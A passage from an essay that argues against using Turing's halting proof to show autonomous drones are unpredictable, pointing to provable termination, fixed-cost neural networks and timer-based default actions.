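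The third step doesn't follow from Turing's proof. The proof rules out a checker that works for every program, but people can often show that a particular program stops. A program that rates 30 acts one after another and picks the best will stop if each rating finishes. People can also show that some programs that learned their principles from data will stop. Many neural networks perform a fixed number of operations for each input, so engineers know that such a network will produce an answer even if they can't predict or explain it.

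Designers can also give any program a time limit. For example, a separate timer could stop the drone's calculation after two seconds and abort the strike unless the program has confirmed it. The drone then always either strikes or aborts, even if its calculation would never have ended. Some limit is necessary anyway, since a proof that the program will eventually stop is no use if the program takes a year to do so. Passamonti requires the agent to decide in the time available, so the relevant test is whether it meets that deadline.

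He could answer that aborting when a timer runs out isn't the drone's own decision, because its designers made the choice in advance. That objection is about moral agency, and it applies whether or not the halting problem is solvable. It also doesn't show that the drone will act badly. In his example, the drone kills civilians because its designers made striking the default.

A time limit doesn't ensure a good result, because the calculation may end just before the program would have found a better option. The default action also has to suit the situation. Aborting a strike may be safe, but a self-driving car that stopped on a motorway whenever its time ran out would cause collisions.
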